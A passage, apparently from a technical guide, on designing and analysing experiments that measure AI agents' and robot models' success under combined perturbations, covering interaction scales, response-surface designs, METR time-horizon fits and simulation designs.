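The log-odds prediction of 14% is lower than any overlap between the two problems' failures can explain. It requires at least six faults on which the agent succeeds under each problem alone but fails under both together. Such failures would occur if each fault left the agent some spare capacity and both problems drew on it, each using up a fixed amount. On the log-odds scale, the agent starts at 2.2, irrelevant files subtract 2.2 and bare messages subtract 1.8, which leaves −1.8, or 14%. The agent would then fail under irrelevant files on every fault that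 it fails on under bare messages, so there would be 50 faults on which it succeeds under each problem alone. With both problems present, it would succeed on only 14 of those 50 and fail on the other 36. *Discourse on measurement* describes the same effect in memory research, where conditions whose effects on memory strength simply add up appear to interact in the probability of recall. The exact prediction depends on how spare capacity varies between faults, but a normal distribution gives a similar figure of 15%.

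However, some shared reserves don't follow the log-odds rule. The repair agent's limit of twelve tool calls is a shared reserve, and in the earlier table of four conditions, length and failing calls did harm only in combination. All four rules predict a 90% success rate for that combination, but the observed rate was 10%. Drawing on the reserve does no harm until it runs out, whereas the log-odds rule assumes that each problem makes some runs fail by itself. A logistic regression without an interaction term would therefore miss the most important result in that table.

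A good fit to one rule also doesn't prove the process behind it. Dey and Koops re-analysed 121 ecological experiments, each with all four cells of a two-by-two table. Mortality was within 5 percentage points of the additive prediction in only 29% of them. It was within the range of five rules' predictions in 54%, above that range in 24%, and below it in 22%. Every rule's errors had a standard deviation above 30 percentage points, so none was reliable. Dey and Koops recommend comparing the data with several rules instead of testing only one.

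### Factor World and the harder-factor rule

Two studies of robots show how much the choice of rule can affect the conclusion. In the earlier one, *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained robots to copy demonstrations of tasks such as picking up a can, then changed the surroundings. Their simulator, Factor World, has 19 tasks and 11 adjustable factors. They studied three of the tasks and seven of the factors: lighting, distracting objects, background, table texture, object texture, table position and camera position.

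Seven factors make 21 pairs, and Xie and colleagues tested all of them. For each pair they calculated

(p₁₁ − the lower of p₁₀ and p₀₁)/(the lower of p₁₀ and p₀₁).

This measure is zero when a pair is exactly as hard as its harder factor alone. It was between −6% and +6% for 16 of the 21 pairs. Two of the other five pairs were easier than their harder factor alone: distracting objects with new lighting, and distracting objects with new object textures. Xie and colleagues concluded that most pairs have no compounding effect, and that "we can study these factors independently of one another".

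The results support the first conclusion better than the second. Under the harder-factor rule, the easier factor has no effect when the harder one is present. In the repair example, bare messages lower success by 30 points when there are few irrelevant files and by nothing when there are many, which is a large interaction on the additive scale. Someone who studied only error messages and improved them would gain nothing in a repository with many irrelevant files. With bare messages, removing those files would raise success only from 50% to 60%, although the experiment on files alone would suggest a gain of 40 points.

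A pair can also fall within the 6% band because its easier factor has very little effect. If adding distracting objects alone eliminates one in twenty of a robot's successes, the multiplication rule predicts a success rate for the pair 5% below that for the harder factor alone, and Xie and colleagues would count that as no compounding. The measure can distinguish the two rules only when both factors substantially reduce success.

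### LIBERO-Plus and the multiplication rule

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) concluded nearly the opposite, that generalization is "intrinsically non-decomposable". They tested vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. The tasks came from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark on which many such models score above 90%. They made seven kinds of change, or perturbation, first one at a time. The table gives success rates for three of their ten models.

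| Condition | OpenVLA-OFT | π₀-fast | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 97.1% | 85.5% | 95.2% |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7% | 66.4% | 4.3% |
| Robot's starting position | 37.2% | 24.8% | 50.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 63.3% | 71.8% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 73.0% | 59.1% |
| Background | 92.4% | 67.7% | 80.0% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 75.8% | 25.3% |
| Layout of objects | 77.1% | 70.3% | 34.3% |

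UniVLA almost never succeeds with a new camera viewpoint but handles a new starting position better than the other two models, so a ranking of factors by difficulty applies only to the model tested. Scores have also risen since. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an overall score of 77.3% on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 69.6% for OpenVLA-OFT.

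Small effects can also be misleading. Rewording the instruction did comparatively little harm, but Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one group of tasks with no instruction. When they asked for a different object, it usually fetched the original one. The model was ignoring the instruction, so its tolerance of new wording was not evidence that it understood the words. They therefore left language out of the next experiment. That experiment tested OpenVLA-OFT on all 15 pairs of the other six perturbations, with 2,000 runs for each pair and each single perturbation.

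Their measure of interaction looks quite different from the one in Factor World. They considered only the successful runs and calculated the covariance between the presence of one perturbation and the presence of the other. A negative covariance means that successes with both perturbations are rarer than the separate frequencies would suggest. With equal numbers of runs in the four cells, the share of successes that come from each cell is its success rate divided by S, the sum of all four rates. The covariance then simplifies to

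(p₀₀p₁₁ − p₁₀p₀₁)/S².

The covariance is zero exactly when p₁₁ = p₁₀p₀₁/p₀₀, which is the multiplication rule. So Fei and colleagues tested whether success ratios multiply, while Xie and colleagues tested whether the harder factor alone determines the result. Their conclusions can't be compared directly, because the same data could support both. For example, if the repair agent succeeded 40% of the time with both problems, its success rate would be 20% below its rate with the harder problem alone, a clear compounding effect by the Factor World measure. But the covariance would be positive, which Fei and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model can handle both perturbations jointly.

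### The same cells under all four rules

Fei and colleagues also published the success rate for every pair. The next table shows the other rules applied to five of these pairs. The single-factor rates come from the pair experiment and differ slightly from those above. The baseline is 97.1%.

| Pair | Harder factor | Ratios multiply | Losses add | Log-odds add | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
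| Background, lighting | 82% | 73% | 71% | 45% | 67% |
| Layout, lighting | 72% | 61% | 57% | 26% | 57% |
| Background, camera | 57% | 51% | 46% | 19% | 38% |
| Noise, starting position | 39% | 29% | 14% | 5% | 22% |
| Camera, starting position | 39% | 23% | −1% | 3% | 19% |

All 15 pairs are below the multiplication prediction, by 3 to 13 points, and all 15 are above the log-odds prediction. Eight are above the additive prediction and seven are below it. Whether perturbations make each other worse therefore depends on the scale. They do in every pair on the multiplicative scale, they soften each other in every pair on the log-odds scale, and the result varies by pair on the additive scale.

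Observed success rates fall reliably below the rates predicted by multiplication. Fei and colleagues found the shortfall statistically significant for 12 of the 15 pairs, using a test based only on the numbers of successes. A test that also uses the numbers of failures puts every pair at least two standard errors below the prediction, provided the runs are independent. An error in the baseline can't explain the shortfall, because every prediction would still exceed the observed rate even if the baseline were 100%. Independent stages therefore don't describe well how OpenVLA-OFT fails. The log-odds rule's predictions are much further from the observed rates, so a smoothly shared reserve doesn't describe the failures well either.

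By the Factor World measure, the 15 pairs are 18 to 51% below their harder factor, whereas most pairs in Factor World were within 6% of theirs. The two studies therefore differ in their results as well as their rules. The reason for the different results is unclear, because the studies used different models, training data, tasks and perturbation strengths.

### What the real-robot runs can distinguish

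Xie and colleagues also tested a physical robot. It succeeded in 91.7% of runs in familiar surroundings, 80.6% with new distracting objects, 52.8% with a new table texture, and 50.0% with both changes. They took this as another case in which two changes together are no harder than the harder one alone.

For a new texture and new objects together, the harder-factor rule predicts 52.8% success, multiplication 46.4%, addition 41.7% and log-odds 29.6%. The observed rate, 50.0%, is about midway between the first two. Each version of a factor had 12 runs, two in each of six picking tasks, and there were three textures and three sets of objects. That gives 36 runs for each change, and the percentages match 19 successes with a new texture, 29 with new objects and 18 with both. With 18 successes in 36 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 34% to 66%, so 36 runs are too few to distinguish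 the harder-factor rule from multiplication. If the harder-factor rule were exactly right, it would take roughly 1,000 runs in each of the four cells to have an 80% chance of rejecting multiplication.

The log-odds prediction of 29.6% is outside the plausible range, but the prediction itself is very uncertain. The total number of runs in the study implies that only 12 were at the baseline, with 11 successes, so one failure more or less would change the baseline odds greatly. The interaction, as a ratio of odds ratios, is about 2.4, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 26. Since this interval includes 1, the data do not exclude the log-odds rule either.

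The other pair tested on the robot, a new texture with a new background, is even less informative because the harder-factor, multiplication and additive predictions are all between 50 and 53%. The robot succeeded in 55.6% of runs. These robot results are compatible with Xie and colleagues' conclusion, but they barely test it.

### Matching outcomes case by case

Success rates alone cannot show whether two perturbations cause failures in the same cases. Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, measured this overlap directly. They set up 400 cases from the LIBERO tasks, each with a fixed starting state and a fixed version of each of six perturbations. They ran six models on every case, with each perturbation alone and with all six together, at three levels of severity.

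This design reveals emergent failures, in which the robot passes all six single-factor tests but fails the combined one, and compensated successes, in which it fails at least one single-factor test but passes the combined one. At medium severity, OpenVLA-OFT had emergent failures in 13.5% of cases and compensated successes in 13.75%. These nearly cancelled out, so the combined success rate was almost the same as the share of cases that passed all six single-factor tests, even though the outcomes differed in more than a quarter of cases.

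Chance could produce some of these changes. A model that succeeded 90% of the time regardless of the perturbation would pass all six single tests in only 53% of cases, and about 42% of cases would look like compensated successes. Sawada and Kasahara repeated the experiment with new random seeds for the three models whose actions are partly random and found similar rates, but purely random changes would also recur at similar rates. Models without that randomness, including OpenVLA-OFT, provide stronger evidence. Even with these models, a slight change in the image may send the arm along a different path, so a changed outcome does not necessarily mean that two perturbations have a specific joint effect.

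They also predicted the result for independent perturbations by multiplying the six success rates, without dividing by the baseline. A case that fails even in the unchanged environment is then counted as a failure six times. For a model that passed 97% of cases regardless of the perturbation, the prediction would be 0.97⁶, or 83%. Part of the overlap they report between perturbations may therefore be failures unrelated to any perturbation.

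Language-model agents also fail in ways that single-factor tests do not reveal. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), which covers 16 models, 18.9% of the failures flagged in runs with several hazards did not occur in any of the matching runs with one hazard. Some of these failures may also be due to chance.

### Choosing the rule before the runs

With four rules available, an experimenter who chooses one after seeing the results can nearly always report the conclusion they prefer. The remedy is to write down the scale and the null rule, and the reason for choosing them, before seeing the results. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), a factorial study of prompts, does this by giving an equation for its additive rule. *Annual Research Review*, an article on developmental disorders, favors the additive scale for public health, where the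 number of people affected matters, and the multiplicative scale for a theory in which risks act in successive stages. By the same reasoning, an operator who wants to know how many repairs will fail should use percentage points, while a researcher who thinks that finding the file and diagnosing the fault are separate stages should test a multiplicative rule.

The next step is to check that the planned experiment can distinguish the rules. Pilot estimates of the baseline and the two single-factor rates are enough to calculate all four predictions. If the predictions are only a few points apart, or all near zero, the factor levels need changing. In *VLA-GAUGE*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that the average robustness score of 12 robot models fell from 16.5 with one category of perturbation to 2.9 with three combined. The models cope badly with three, but a score that low leaves almost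 no room to measure how the perturbations combine. The baseline needs as many runs as the other cells, because the additive, multiplication and log-odds predictions all depend on it.

After the runs, the experimenter should plot the success rate against the level of one factor, with a separate line for each level of the second factor and an interval around each point. The two lines show the conditional effects. If they cross, one factor helps at one level of the other factor and hurts at its other level, and no change of scale can remove that interaction. If they don't cross, a change of scale can usually remove it, as *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains. The table of 90, 90, 90 and 10% is an exception. Its lines meet at 90%, so the effect is zero at one level of length and large at the other, and no change of scale can make the two effects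 equal.

Finally, the report should give the number of passes and runs in every cell, including the baseline, so that readers can apply a different rule. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors* notes that public health guidelines recommend reporting interactions on both the additive and the multiplicative scale. The report should also list the rules that the data exclude. Suppose the repair agent makes 100 runs in each cell and passes 90 at baseline, 50 with many irrelevant files, 60 with bare messages and 25 with both. The 25% pass rate with both is well below the 50% that a single bottleneck would give, but it is compatible with the other three rules.

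## Response surfaces and the fitted success boundary

Tests at two levels can show that failing tool calls hurt the repair agent, and hurt it more when repairs are long, but not the failure rate at which its success drops to 50%. Under the twelve-call limit described earlier, a twelve-step repair succeeds 90% of the time when no calls fail and 13% of the time when 15% of calls fail. A straight line between these two results crosses 50% at a failure rate of about 8%, but success actually drops to 50% at about 5%. An operator who relied on the straight line and accepted a failure rate of 7.5% would expect about half of these repairs to succeed, but only 35% would.

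### Centre points and curvature

Adding a centre point, with every numerical factor midway between its two levels, checks for curvature with the fewest extra runs. For length and failing calls, the centre point is eight steps and a 7.5% failure rate. If the log-odds of success change linearly with each factor, with or without an interaction, the log-odds at the centre equal the average of the log-odds at the corners. A difference between the two is evidence of curvature.

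In the twelve-call mechanism, for example, the four corners have success rates of about 90, 90, 90 and 13%, and the average of their log-odds corresponds to 76%. But at the centre the agent succeeds 90% of the time, because few eight-step repairs use up their four spare calls.

Curvature depends on the scale, just as interaction does. Corner success rates of 95, 73, 88 and 12% average 67%, but averaging their log-odds and converting back gives 73%. A success rate of 73% at the centre would therefore indicate curvature in percentage points but not in log-odds. The experimenter should check for curvature on the scale of the equation they intend to fit.

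The test is also fairly weak for pass-or-fail results. With 40 runs at each of these four corners and 40 at the centre, the centre rate would have to be below about 53% or above about 87% to differ significantly from 73%, so failing to detect curvature is poor evidence that there is none. A single centre point also measures only the combined curvature of all the factors. It cannot show which factor is responsible, and opposite curvatures in two factors can cancel.

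### Central composite and Box-Behnken designs

The experimenter adds axial points to separate the factors' curvatures. Each axial point moves one factor away from the centre and keeps the others there. A two-level design with a centre point and two axial points per factor is called a central composite design. For five factors, the half fraction with E = ABCD has 16 corners, and the 10 axial points and one centre point bring the total to 27. Testing every combination of three levels would take 3⁵ = 243 points.

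The experimenter chooses α, the distance of the axial points from the centre. With 16 corners, α = 2 makes the precision of the fitted surface depend only on distance from the centre, which is useful if nobody knows in advance which direction matters. But it would require repairs of 0 and 16 steps, and tool failure rates of −7.5%, which is impossible, and 22.5%. The experimenter could instead put the axial points at 0% and 15% and move the corners in to 3.75% and 11.25%, but the design would then omit the hardest combinations. For agents, α = 1 is usually more practical because it keeps every setting within the original range and needs only three levels of each factor.

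George Box and Donald Behnken published an alternative in 1960 that has no corner points. With five factors, the design tests all four combinations of low and high for each of the ten pairs of factors, while the other three factors stay at their middle values. A centre point brings the total to 41 points. The table compares the designs.

| Numerical factors | Coefficients to estimate | Central composite | Box-Behnken | All three-level combinations |
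|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 15 | 13 | 27 |
| 4 | 15 | 25 | 25 | 81 |
| 5 | 21 | 27 | 41 | 243 |

A Box-Behnken design omits the extreme combinations of factors, which is useful when they are impossible or dangerous to run, as they may be in a chemical plant. For agents this omission is a serious drawback, because a failure that needs three hard conditions at once would never occur in the five-factor design. The central composite design is also smaller with five factors, so it is generally the better choice here.

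Both designs need a middle level for each factor, but missing information (B) and error messages (E) have only two levels. To use the 27-point design, the experimenter has to define them as numerical quantities, such as the share of necessary facts left out of the instructions and the number of lines kept from each error message. Alternatively, the experimenter can run the 15-point design for the other three factors at each of the four combinations of B and E, which takes 60 points.

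### The second-order equation and its original purpose

These designs supply enough information to fit a second-order equation,

y = β₀ + Σβᵢxᵢ + Σβᵢᵢxᵢ² + Σβᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ,

where the x's are coded factor levels and the last sum includes each pair of factors once. For pass-or-fail results, y is the log-odds of success. The βᵢ terms give the slopes, the βᵢᵢ terms the curvature and the βᵢⱼ terms the interactions.

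Box and Wilson originally wanted to find the best operating conditions for chemical processes. In their procedure, the experimenter fits a plane to the results of a small factorial experiment, moves the settings in the direction that raises the yield fastest, and repeats this until the gains stop. The experimenter then fits a second-order equation in that region and sets its slopes to zero to estimate the optimum.

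An agent's best conditions are usually obvious: short repairs, reliable tools and complete instructions. The experimenter wants the contour where the success rate equals a stated figure, which is usually on a sloping part of the surface. Accuracy matters more there than near a peak, where the surface is flat and a mistake about the exact optimum reduces yield only slightly. At the boundary, an error in the fitted log-odds moves the threshold by that error divided by the slope. If the log-odds fall by 1.5 for each coded unit of length, an error of 0.3 moves the threshold by 0.2 units, or 0.8 steps. If they fall by only 0.3 per unit, the same error moves it by four steps.

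A second-order equation can describe a peak in success, but it misrepresents a continuing decline because its curve must eventually turn back up. Suppose the fitted equation for length alone is log-odds = 1 − 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₁². Predicted success falls from 95% at 4 steps to 50% at 12, as expected, but it starts to rise beyond 14 steps and exceeds 50% again beyond 16.

Trinca and Gilmour (2025), in *Pseudo-Bayesian Optimal Designs for Fitting Fractional Polynomial Response Surface Models*, discuss a way to fit curved surfaces without adding higher powers, which are hard to interpret and can give unrealistic predictions. They replace x with xᵃ or log x and estimate the power a from the data. The levels must be positive, so the usual −1 and +1 coding does not work. They note that three-level and central composite designs can be inefficient for estimating the power. The best design depends on the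 unknown parameter values, so they average over a range of plausible ones. Their models are for continuous outcomes. For agents, a simpler option is to choose log x in advance for a factor that acts multiplicatively, such as length. The middle level between 4 and 12 steps is then about 7 instead of 8.

### Deriving the boundary

Suppose the experimenter finds no important curvature and fits the following equation to length (x₁) and failing calls (x₂), with the other factors at their easy levels:

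log-odds = 1 − 1.5x₁ − 1.0x₂ − 0.5x₁x₂.

Here x₁ = (steps − 8)/4 and x₂ = (failure rate − 7.5%)/7.5%. The equation gives the corner rates of 95, 73, 88 and 12% used above.

A success probability of 50% means log-odds of 0. Setting the left side to 0 and collecting the terms that contain x₁ gives x₁(1.5 + 0.5x₂) = 1 − x₂, so

x₁ = (1 − x₂)/(1.5 + 0.5x₂).

When 15% of calls fail, x₂ = 1 and x₁ = 0, so the threshold is 8 steps. When 7.5% fail, x₁ = 1/1.5 = 0.67 and the threshold is 10.7 steps, so the agent passes more than half of ten-step repairs and slightly less than half of eleven-step ones. When none fail, x₁ = 2 and the threshold is 16 steps.

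To find the boundary for a success probability q other than 50%, the experimenter subtracts log(q/(1 − q)) from the numerator. At 90% this term is log 9, or about 2.2, and the boundary moves a long way towards the easiest conditions.

| Tool calls that fail | 50% threshold | 80% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16 steps | 10.5 | 7.2 |
| 7.5% | 10.7 | 7.0 | 4.8 |
| 15% | 8 | 5.2 | 3.6 |

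An operator who needs nine repairs in ten to succeed can allow up to seven steps with perfect tools, but only four when 7.5% of calls fail. The gap between the 50% and 90% success thresholds narrows from 8.8 steps with perfect tools to 4.4 when 15% of calls fail, because success falls faster with each added step when tools are unreliable. Shifting the 50% boundary by a fixed number of steps therefore doesn't give the 90% boundary.

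Two entries in the table, 16 steps and 3.6 steps, are extrapolations outside the tested range of 4 to 12, so they depend on the fitted line continuing unchanged where there are no runs. With perfect tools, the equation gives a success rate of 73% at 12 steps, so the results support only a threshold above 12. If the agent is limited to twelve calls, a thirteen-step repair is impossible and the figure of 16 is wrong. A prediction can also be an extrapolation when every factor is within its own range. For example, a Box-Behnken experiment includes both twelve-step repairs and high failure rates, but its prediction for a corner where all five factors are at their hard levels is an extrapolation.

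### Intervals for a threshold

A threshold is a ratio of two estimates, and the uncertainty in the denominator matters most. With no failing calls, the equation reduces to log-odds = 2 − 1.0x₁, so the threshold is 2/1.0 = 2. With 40 runs at each corner, the slope of 1.0 has a standard error of about 0.4. If the intercept stays at 2, a slope two standard errors steeper (1.8) would move the threshold to about 1.1, while one two standard errors shallower (0.2) would move it to 10. A symmetric interval around the threshold would hide this difference.

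Edgar Fieller's method gives a confidence interval for the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The experimenter calculates the fitted log-odds of success and their standard error at each possible length, and keeps the lengths where the log-odds do not differ significantly from zero. These lengths form the interval. When 15% of calls fail, the estimate of 8 steps has a 95% interval from 6.6 to 9.4. With no failures, the estimate of 16 steps has an interval from about 13 to 40. With 20 runs at each corner instead of 40, the second interval correctly has no upper end, because the data no longer rule out that length has no effect when tools are reliable.

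Fieller's method in this form treats runs as independent, so its intervals are too narrow when faults differ in difficulty. The bootstrap can allow for those differences. The experimenter draws faults at random from the original set, with replacement, until the new set is the same size, keeps all the runs for each fault drawn, refits the equation and recalculates the threshold. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the thresholds form the interval. Some resamples will have no threshold in the tested range, or none at all. The experimenter should count these as thresholds beyond the relevant end of the range, because discarding them makes the interval look more precise than it is.

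Both methods assume that the equation is right. With a limit of twelve calls, every repair in the interval of 13 to 40 steps would be impossible.

### METR's time-horizon curve

The best-known fitted threshold for AI agents has only one factor, the time skilled people take to complete a task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, records this time for software tasks and gives the same tasks to agents. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which its fitted probability of success is 50%. The human time measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works.

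METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the equation, which is a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time. It is equivalent to

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success falls. The threshold for any other success probability p is h(1/p − 1)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon about 70 minutes. The same formula implies a 90% horizon of about 18 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why the organisation does not publish a 99% figure: it would need many more very short tasks, and the result would depend heavily on the choice of method and on any broken tasks.

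METR compares different tasks that happen to take people different times, rather than lengthening one task while holding everything else fixed, so its tasks are not design points in a factorial experiment. A 50% horizon therefore does not mean that an agent has a 50% chance of success on each task of that length. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

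The assumed shape of the curve affects estimates even in the middle of the range. According to *How to game the METR plot*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its fitted 50% horizon was only 59 minutes because its failure on every task of two to four hours pulled the whole curve down. Easy tasks can also distort the threshold. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the results were strictly better. Its occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

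METR's hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples task families, then tasks, then attempts, gives very wide intervals near the end of the task range. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The upper end is more than five times the estimate and beyond every task in the suite, none of which takes people over 30 hours. The interval is lopsided for a similar reason to the interval of 13 to 40 steps, because few hard tasks constrain the far end of the curve.

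Human task time, the factor here, is also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Its rough correction for this noise would lower the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40% with the standard curve. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%, and that accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. Since correcting for noise lowers the horizon and accounting for failed attempts raises it, a published horizon is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

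Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They fitted a spline, a flexible curve made of joined pieces, to data from 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Moving a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted results on held-out task families better than a straight line on all twelve measures they used. Much of the gain was for older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so the correction matters less for current ones. The line may not stay straight for tasks longer than those tested.

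The newest models exceed that range, and METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. In November 2026 METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continue to improve exponentially, but the models remain weaker at judgment than at coding, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful. Adding longer tasks is the right way to avoid extrapolation. Open-ended tasks, however, change the kind of work as well as its length, and a single threshold in hours cannot describe both.

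### Length and messiness

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), had already looked beyond length by scoring the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors that distinguish hard real work from tidy test problems, such as whether resources are limited and whether the task is novel. Agents did much worse on the messier tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model passed more than 30% of the messiest half, and argues that this should have been the headline result.

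The objection is a good reason not to use a horizon to forecast performance on ordinary office work, but it is weaker evidence about messiness itself. If messy tasks also tend to be longer, splitting the tasks into halves mixes the two effects, and a total score does not show which of the 16 factors lower performance. The models were also from early 2025 or before, so the 30% figure is out of date.

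Existing tasks may not allow a clean separation of the effects of length and messiness. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* looked for measurable properties of METR's tasks that predict how hard they are for AI. It found little or no support for the hypotheses it tested, probably because of the limits of the data and the method. An experimenter could separate the effects better by building short and long versions of each task, with and without a changing environment or a scarce resource. The boundary equation would then include terms for messiness and give a different time horizon for each kind.

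### Measurement layouts

A response surface describes one agent in one family of environments. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) proposes measurement layouts, which are meant to carry over to new tasks. A measurement layout is a statistical model in which each task has demands, the agent has a level of each matching ability, and the probability of success depends on ability minus demand. With a logistic function, for example, the probability is 50% when the two are equal and higher when ability exceeds demand. The experimenter specifies each task's demands, estimates the agent's abilities from its passes and failures, and uses those estimates to predict the probability of success on any new task whose demands are known.

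Burden and colleagues tested this with 68 competition entries in Animal-AI, a simulated 3D arena where agents search for a reward in tasks modeled on animal experiments. They used 69 simple tasks that differed in the reward's size, distance and direction. For each agent, they estimated navigation ability, visual ability, bias towards left or right, and unexplained noise. A reward that is distant or behind the agent requires more navigation ability, and a small reward requires better vision. The tasks have to vary these two requirements separately, or the effects of the two abilities would be aliased.

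With this layout, the experimenter must also decide whether one ability can compensate for another. If it can, they add the margins (ability minus demand). If it can't, they convert each margin to a probability and multiply the probabilities. Suppose the repair agent has a margin of +4 for finding the right file and −3 for diagnosing the fault. Adding them gives log-odds of +1, or a success rate of 73%. Multiplying gives 98% × 5%, or about 5%, because an agent that finds the right file still fails if it can't diagnose the fault.

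With addition, the 50% boundary in the plane of the two demands is a straight line, so easing one demand always makes room for more of the other. With multiplication, the boundary curves like a rounded corner, and beyond a certain point no amount of help with the search makes up for a hard diagnosis. These are the log-odds and multiplication rules for combining two factors, applied to whole ranges of demand. Burden and colleagues chose multiplication for navigation and vision from their knowledge of the task, without testing it against addition. Their choice is plausible because an agent that cannot see the reward gains nothing from moving well. However, Fei and colleagues tested pairs of perturbations on a robot model and got results between the two rules, so neither rule should be assumed without testing.

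To check the predictions, Burden and colleagues withheld a random fifth of the tasks, estimated the abilities from the rest, and repeated this 15 times. For agents that passed between 20 and 70% of tasks, the layout predicted the withheld results better than the agent's overall pass rate did. This is encouraging, but the comparison is weak because the overall pass rate ignores the task's features. A logistic regression on size, distance and direction would be a fairer comparison. The estimates for individual agents were also imprecise. One agent with 54% accuracy had an estimated navigation ability of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 5.3, with a standard deviation of 1.1.

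A second test used 30 synthetic agents with known abilities. One team of researchers built the agents, and another, which did not know their design, inferred their abilities from their results on tasks about object permanence, the understanding that hidden objects still exist. The second team described about 75% of the agents correctly and did especially well with those that understood object permanence but had one specific weakness. It did not detect agents that merely went to where they had last seen the reward. It also misjudged an agent that could track hidden objects only under cups, because the layout had no term for task type. The average error for object permanence, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.28 across all the agents and 0.13 for the 13 built only from features in the layout.

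A layout can predict success on new tasks only if their difficulty comes from demands it already includes. For the repair agent, it could reasonably predict success on tasks that combine known demands for search and diagnosis in a new proportion. It could not predict the effect of a second agent editing the same files unless some earlier runs had included one.

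## How simulation studies use designed experiments

An experimenter needs some idea of the surface's shape before the first run to fit a second-order equation or choose a measurement layout. People who experiment on computer simulations often have no such idea, but they can usually do far more runs than a farmer or a factory engineer. They have therefore developed designs that assume less about the surface.

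### How a simulation differs from a field trial

*A User's Guide to the Brave New World of Designing Simulation Experiments* (Kleijnen, Sanchez and colleagues, 2005) argues that most textbook designs came from real-world experiments and suit simulations poorly. A field experimenter can rarely control more than about ten factors, and many published experiments have fewer than five. In a simulation, every number in the program is a possible factor. MANA, a program for simulating soldiers and civilians, has over 20 adjustable factors for each of a simulated person's 49 possible states, and thousands in all. Conditions that nobody controls in reality, such as the weather, can also be factors, so an experimenter can look for a policy that works in most weather instead of one that is best on an average day.

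Simulation experiments also differ from farm experiments in timing. A farmer has one growing season and has to commit to a whole design in advance. Simulation runs mostly happen one after another, so the experimenter can start with a small design, check whether a simple equation fits, and add points only if it does not. Field experimenters distrust results collected over a long period because conditions drift, but a simulation program stays the same until someone edits it. Some runs are slow, however. Kleijnen and colleagues had seen run times from under a second to over 100 hours per design point.

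Standard analyses of field trials assume that random error is about equally large at every design point, but in simulations it can vary enormously. Waiting times in a simulated queue, for example, vary much more as the load approaches capacity. For pass-or-fail results, the success probability determines the variance. For an outcome such as the number of tool calls, the experimenter has to estimate the variance from repeated runs at each design point.

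Simulated surfaces can also be rough, with sudden steps or regions where a tiny change in a factor has an unpredictable effect. Kleijnen and colleagues cite a study that made billions of runs of a simple combat model with no randomness and found chaotic behavior throughout. Someone who tested only a few points would have mistaken this behavior for random noise.

Broad designs are also good at exposing programming errors. One analyst found that the barriers in a combat simulation stopped movement but not gunfire, so they worked like ditches rather than walls. Another found that raising the speed setting did not always make the simulated soldiers faster. Test environments for language-model agents can easily contain similar errors, and an experimenter who varies only a few settings may never notice them.

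### Capture the flag with 4, 121 and 11 points

Sanchez and colleagues compare designs using invented results for a game of capture the flag. The factors are the blue team's speed and stealth. A two-level design tests the four combinations of low and high values, and the blue team does well only when both are high. The obvious conclusion is that the team needs high levels of both.

On a grid of 121 points, with 11 levels of each factor, the team does badly if it is slow or has almost no stealth, needs fairly high speed but only minimal stealth to succeed, and has mixed results in between. The results at the four corners were accurate but misleading, because the low level of stealth was below the minimum and the high level was far more than the team needed.

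Sanchez and colleagues then cover the same square with only 11 points by using a Latin hypercube, a design in which each level of each factor occurs exactly once. These are the points in order of speed.

| Speed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | 11 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 8 |

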